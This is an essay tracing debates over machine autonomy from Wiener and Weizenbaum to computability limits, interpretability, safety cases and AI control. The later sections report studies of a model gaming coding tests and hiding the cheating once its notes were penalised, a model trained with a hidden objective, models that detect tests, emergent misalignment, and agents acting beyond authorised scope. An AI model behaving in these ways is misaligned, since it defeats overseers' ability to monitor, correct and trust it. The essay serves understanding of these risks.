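The engineer David Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler, both at the University of Washington, answered Wiener in *Science* in November 1962. History of Information's *The Man-Computer Relationship* reprints the opening and conclusions of their article. Johnson and Kobler wanted computers to be used more, but they worried that people were giving computers responsibilities that people could handle better. They thought people do this when they feel unsure of their own judgement and want a neat answer. Time pressure and the "aura of respectability" around computer output then tempt people to accept the output without question.

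Their rule was that until machines met certain requirements, no automatic decision system should act on people without "intervening realistic human processing". In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener adapted the biblical saying about Caesar into a similar rule, to give people what belongs to people and computers what belongs to computers. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

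The rule is sensible, but it works only if the person has time to think. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions an hour and a careful review takes two minutes. Reviewing every decision would require more than 33 people working without a break. A single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each decision and would probably approve nearly everything. The company could have him review only the decisions that would be hard to reverse, but someone would first have to identify these reliably.

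### Programs that nobody understands

Wiener had mostly discussed machines that learn. Weizenbaum argued that people could lose their understanding of ordinary programs too. He wrote in 1972 that the possibility Wiener described had long since become reality, and he devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* to "incomprehensible programs".

According to Weizenbaum, programmers seldom build a large system from a theory of what it should do. They get something working and patch it whenever it fails. Other programmers join, add their own patches and leave. In a payroll program, for example, one programmer might add a special rule for night workers. Five years later, another might change the hour when the working day begins, and the rule would stop applying to half of them. Each programmer would understand his own change, but nobody would know how the two interact. After enough such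 changes, people still depend on the program but are afraid to alter it.

Rosenberg (1980) made the idea more precise in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised at MIT. She argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it and for what purpose, not only on the system itself. An airline reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. She also counted the people who designed, maintained and used the computer as part of the system. A program with tidy code could still be incomprehensible in her sense if its users no longer knew how it related to the problem they thought it was solving.

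She opened with a passage from *Autonomous Technology* (1977), in which the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that nobody understands how all the parts of a technological society fit together. People must therefore take it on faith that the parts work and that other specialists know what they are doing. People rely on many things besides computers in this way, and that isn't always bad. Few passengers understand how an aeroplane works, but they have good reason to board one because engineers have tested its parts and investigators study crashes.

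Rosenberg distinguished relying on a system from trusting it without justification. She wrote that people who use a large system must either redo the computer's work or accept its output uncritically. Users can usually check a sample of the output instead, as an accountant might, but they learn little from it about how the system will behave in circumstances that have never arisen.

Weizenbaum sometimes blamed incomprehensible programs for failures that had other causes. He described how officials believed false reports about the secret American bombing of Cambodia because the reports came from the Pentagon's computers. But officers had supplied the false data, so a program that everybody understood would have printed the same reports.

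### What computability theory adds

Rosenberg considered program verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Turing's 1936 work had already led to the result, now known as the halting problem, that rules out a general checker able to do this for every program. Christopher Strachey, whose checkers program had been a model for Samuel's, published a short version of the proof in 1965 and recalled that Turing had once explained it to him on a train.

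Suppose that a checker H could take any program and any input, and always say correctly whether the program would eventually stop. Then a programmer could use H to build another program, D:

1. D receives the text of some program P.
2. D asks H whether P would stop if it were given its own text as input.
3. If H answers "yes", D runs for ever. If H answers "no", D stops at once.

When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. Running a program and waiting can't replace the checker, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

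In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much broader result about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print "LAUNCH". For any program P and input x, we could write a new program that runs P on x without printing anything and then prints "LAUNCH". The new program prints the word exactly when P stops on x, so the checker would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

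The proof about the halting problem is generally accepted, as Rapaport notes, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, used it to argue that no procedure could reliably stop a superintelligent machine from doing harm. Their argument assumes that the procedure must give a correct yes or no for every possible program. A cautious checker could instead run only the programs it can prove safe. It would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one if its proofs and its definition of harm were right.

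Rice's theorem does not prevent proofs about particular programs. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program that counts down from ten will stop. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took some 20 person-years, including work on the proof tools. Designers can also make a program's behavior easier to predict. A program that a timer switches off after ten seconds will stop, whatever its code, and a program with no connection to a missile cannot launch one through its own output.

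A neural network is a restricted design in this sense. A language model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text, so it always stops if its developers limit the length of the answer. Its size makes it hard to check. With 100,000 possible pieces of text, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 pieces, so nobody can try them all. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but those networks had 300 artificial neurons each, and language models are vastly larger. If a model can write programs and run them without limits, Rice's theorem applies again to what those programs do.

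A proof also needs a specification. An engineer can state exactly when two aircraft are too close, but nobody has an exact definition of harmful advice. If a developer proves that a model satisfies a poor definition, the proof shows only that the model will carry out what Wiener called a colourful imitation of the intended purpose.

### Looking inside trained models

Samuel could read his program's weights because he had chosen what each one measured. A language model's weights have no such labels, so researchers have to work out what groups of numbers represent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic approximated parts of a model with a more readable network and traced which internal patterns influenced an answer. They then altered some of those patterns to see whether the answer changed as they expected.

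When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the approximate total while another calculated that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so its explanation was a poor guide to its calculation. In another test, the model prepared possible rhymes before writing the second line of a couplet. When the researchers suppressed one of them, "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

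This is better evidence of understanding than a description after the fact, because the researchers predicted what a change would do before making it. But they reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding a single short answer could take hours, which recalls Wiener's point about delay.

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether such methods could help an outsider find a model's aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a model to favour answers that it had learned a scoring program would rate highly, even when users would not want them. For example, it might add chocolate to a recipe where chocolate didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three with access to its weights and training data found the aim, while the team that could only converse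 with it did not. This suggests that inspection helps. However, the training data contained documents about the planted aim, which made it easier to find than one that arose by accident.

Developers can also read the notes that many models write while working on a problem. In a 2025 study, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model programming tasks and rewarded it when its code passed automatic tests. The model sometimes found ways to pass without writing working code, much as Samuel's program could have satisfied its instruction by counting squares. A second model that read the notes caught 95% of certain tricks, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions and final code. But when the researchers also penalised suspicious notes in training, the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Reading the notes helps developers supervise a model, but using them to correct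 the model can make them less informative.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Since nobody can check a whole model, developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require them for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, works through the example of a company that uses an AI agent internally and wants to prevent it from leaking data. The example does not assume that the agent has good aims, so one team tries to make it leak data in a test environment to see whether the company's monitors catch it. The company must then argue that this team drew out the agent's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards will work at least as well in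 real use, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious enough.

Testing cannot easily replace proof, even when a system passes every test. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the usual statistical rule puts its failure rate at no more than about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a system used a million times a day could still fail about 300 times a day. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a million successful tests may be poor evidence of what it will do for customers.

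In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work, which it judged very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and broadly agreed with its conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic's safety policy has included regular risk reports since February 2026. Such a report gives outsiders specific claims to dispute, unlike the patched programs Weizenbaum described. The company writing it still has to judge how much the evidence supports, and has a reason to judge generously if it wants to release the model.

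### Intentions that nobody specified

Trained models have made Samuel's claim about intentions harder to defend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not point them out. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

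Samuel could say that people had still put everything in, since they wrote the text, chose the examples and designed the training procedure. That is true in Lovelace's sense, but it isn't reassuring, because none of those people had specified an aim of enslaving anyone. His reply to Wiener depended on the stronger claim that a machine's apparent intentions are those its programmer specified, or are derived from them by his rules. That was roughly true of the checkers program, whose aim and features Samuel had chosen, but it isn't true of a model that comes out of training with tendencies its developers must discover by experiment.

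Samuel was right that a machine can behave in surprising ways without a will of its own, and none of these experiments shows that a model has one. But the evidence now clearly favours Wiener on whether makers can foresee what a learning machine will do and whether their instructions will express what they want. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents had acted outside the scope the companies had authorised.

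Wiener's argument about speed is less settled, because people can choose how much a machine may do before someone checks its work. A company can make an agent wait for approval before it deletes files or spends money, and can keep copies so that mistakes can be undone. But waiting for approval uses up some of the time the company hoped to save, and a competitor may decide not to wait.
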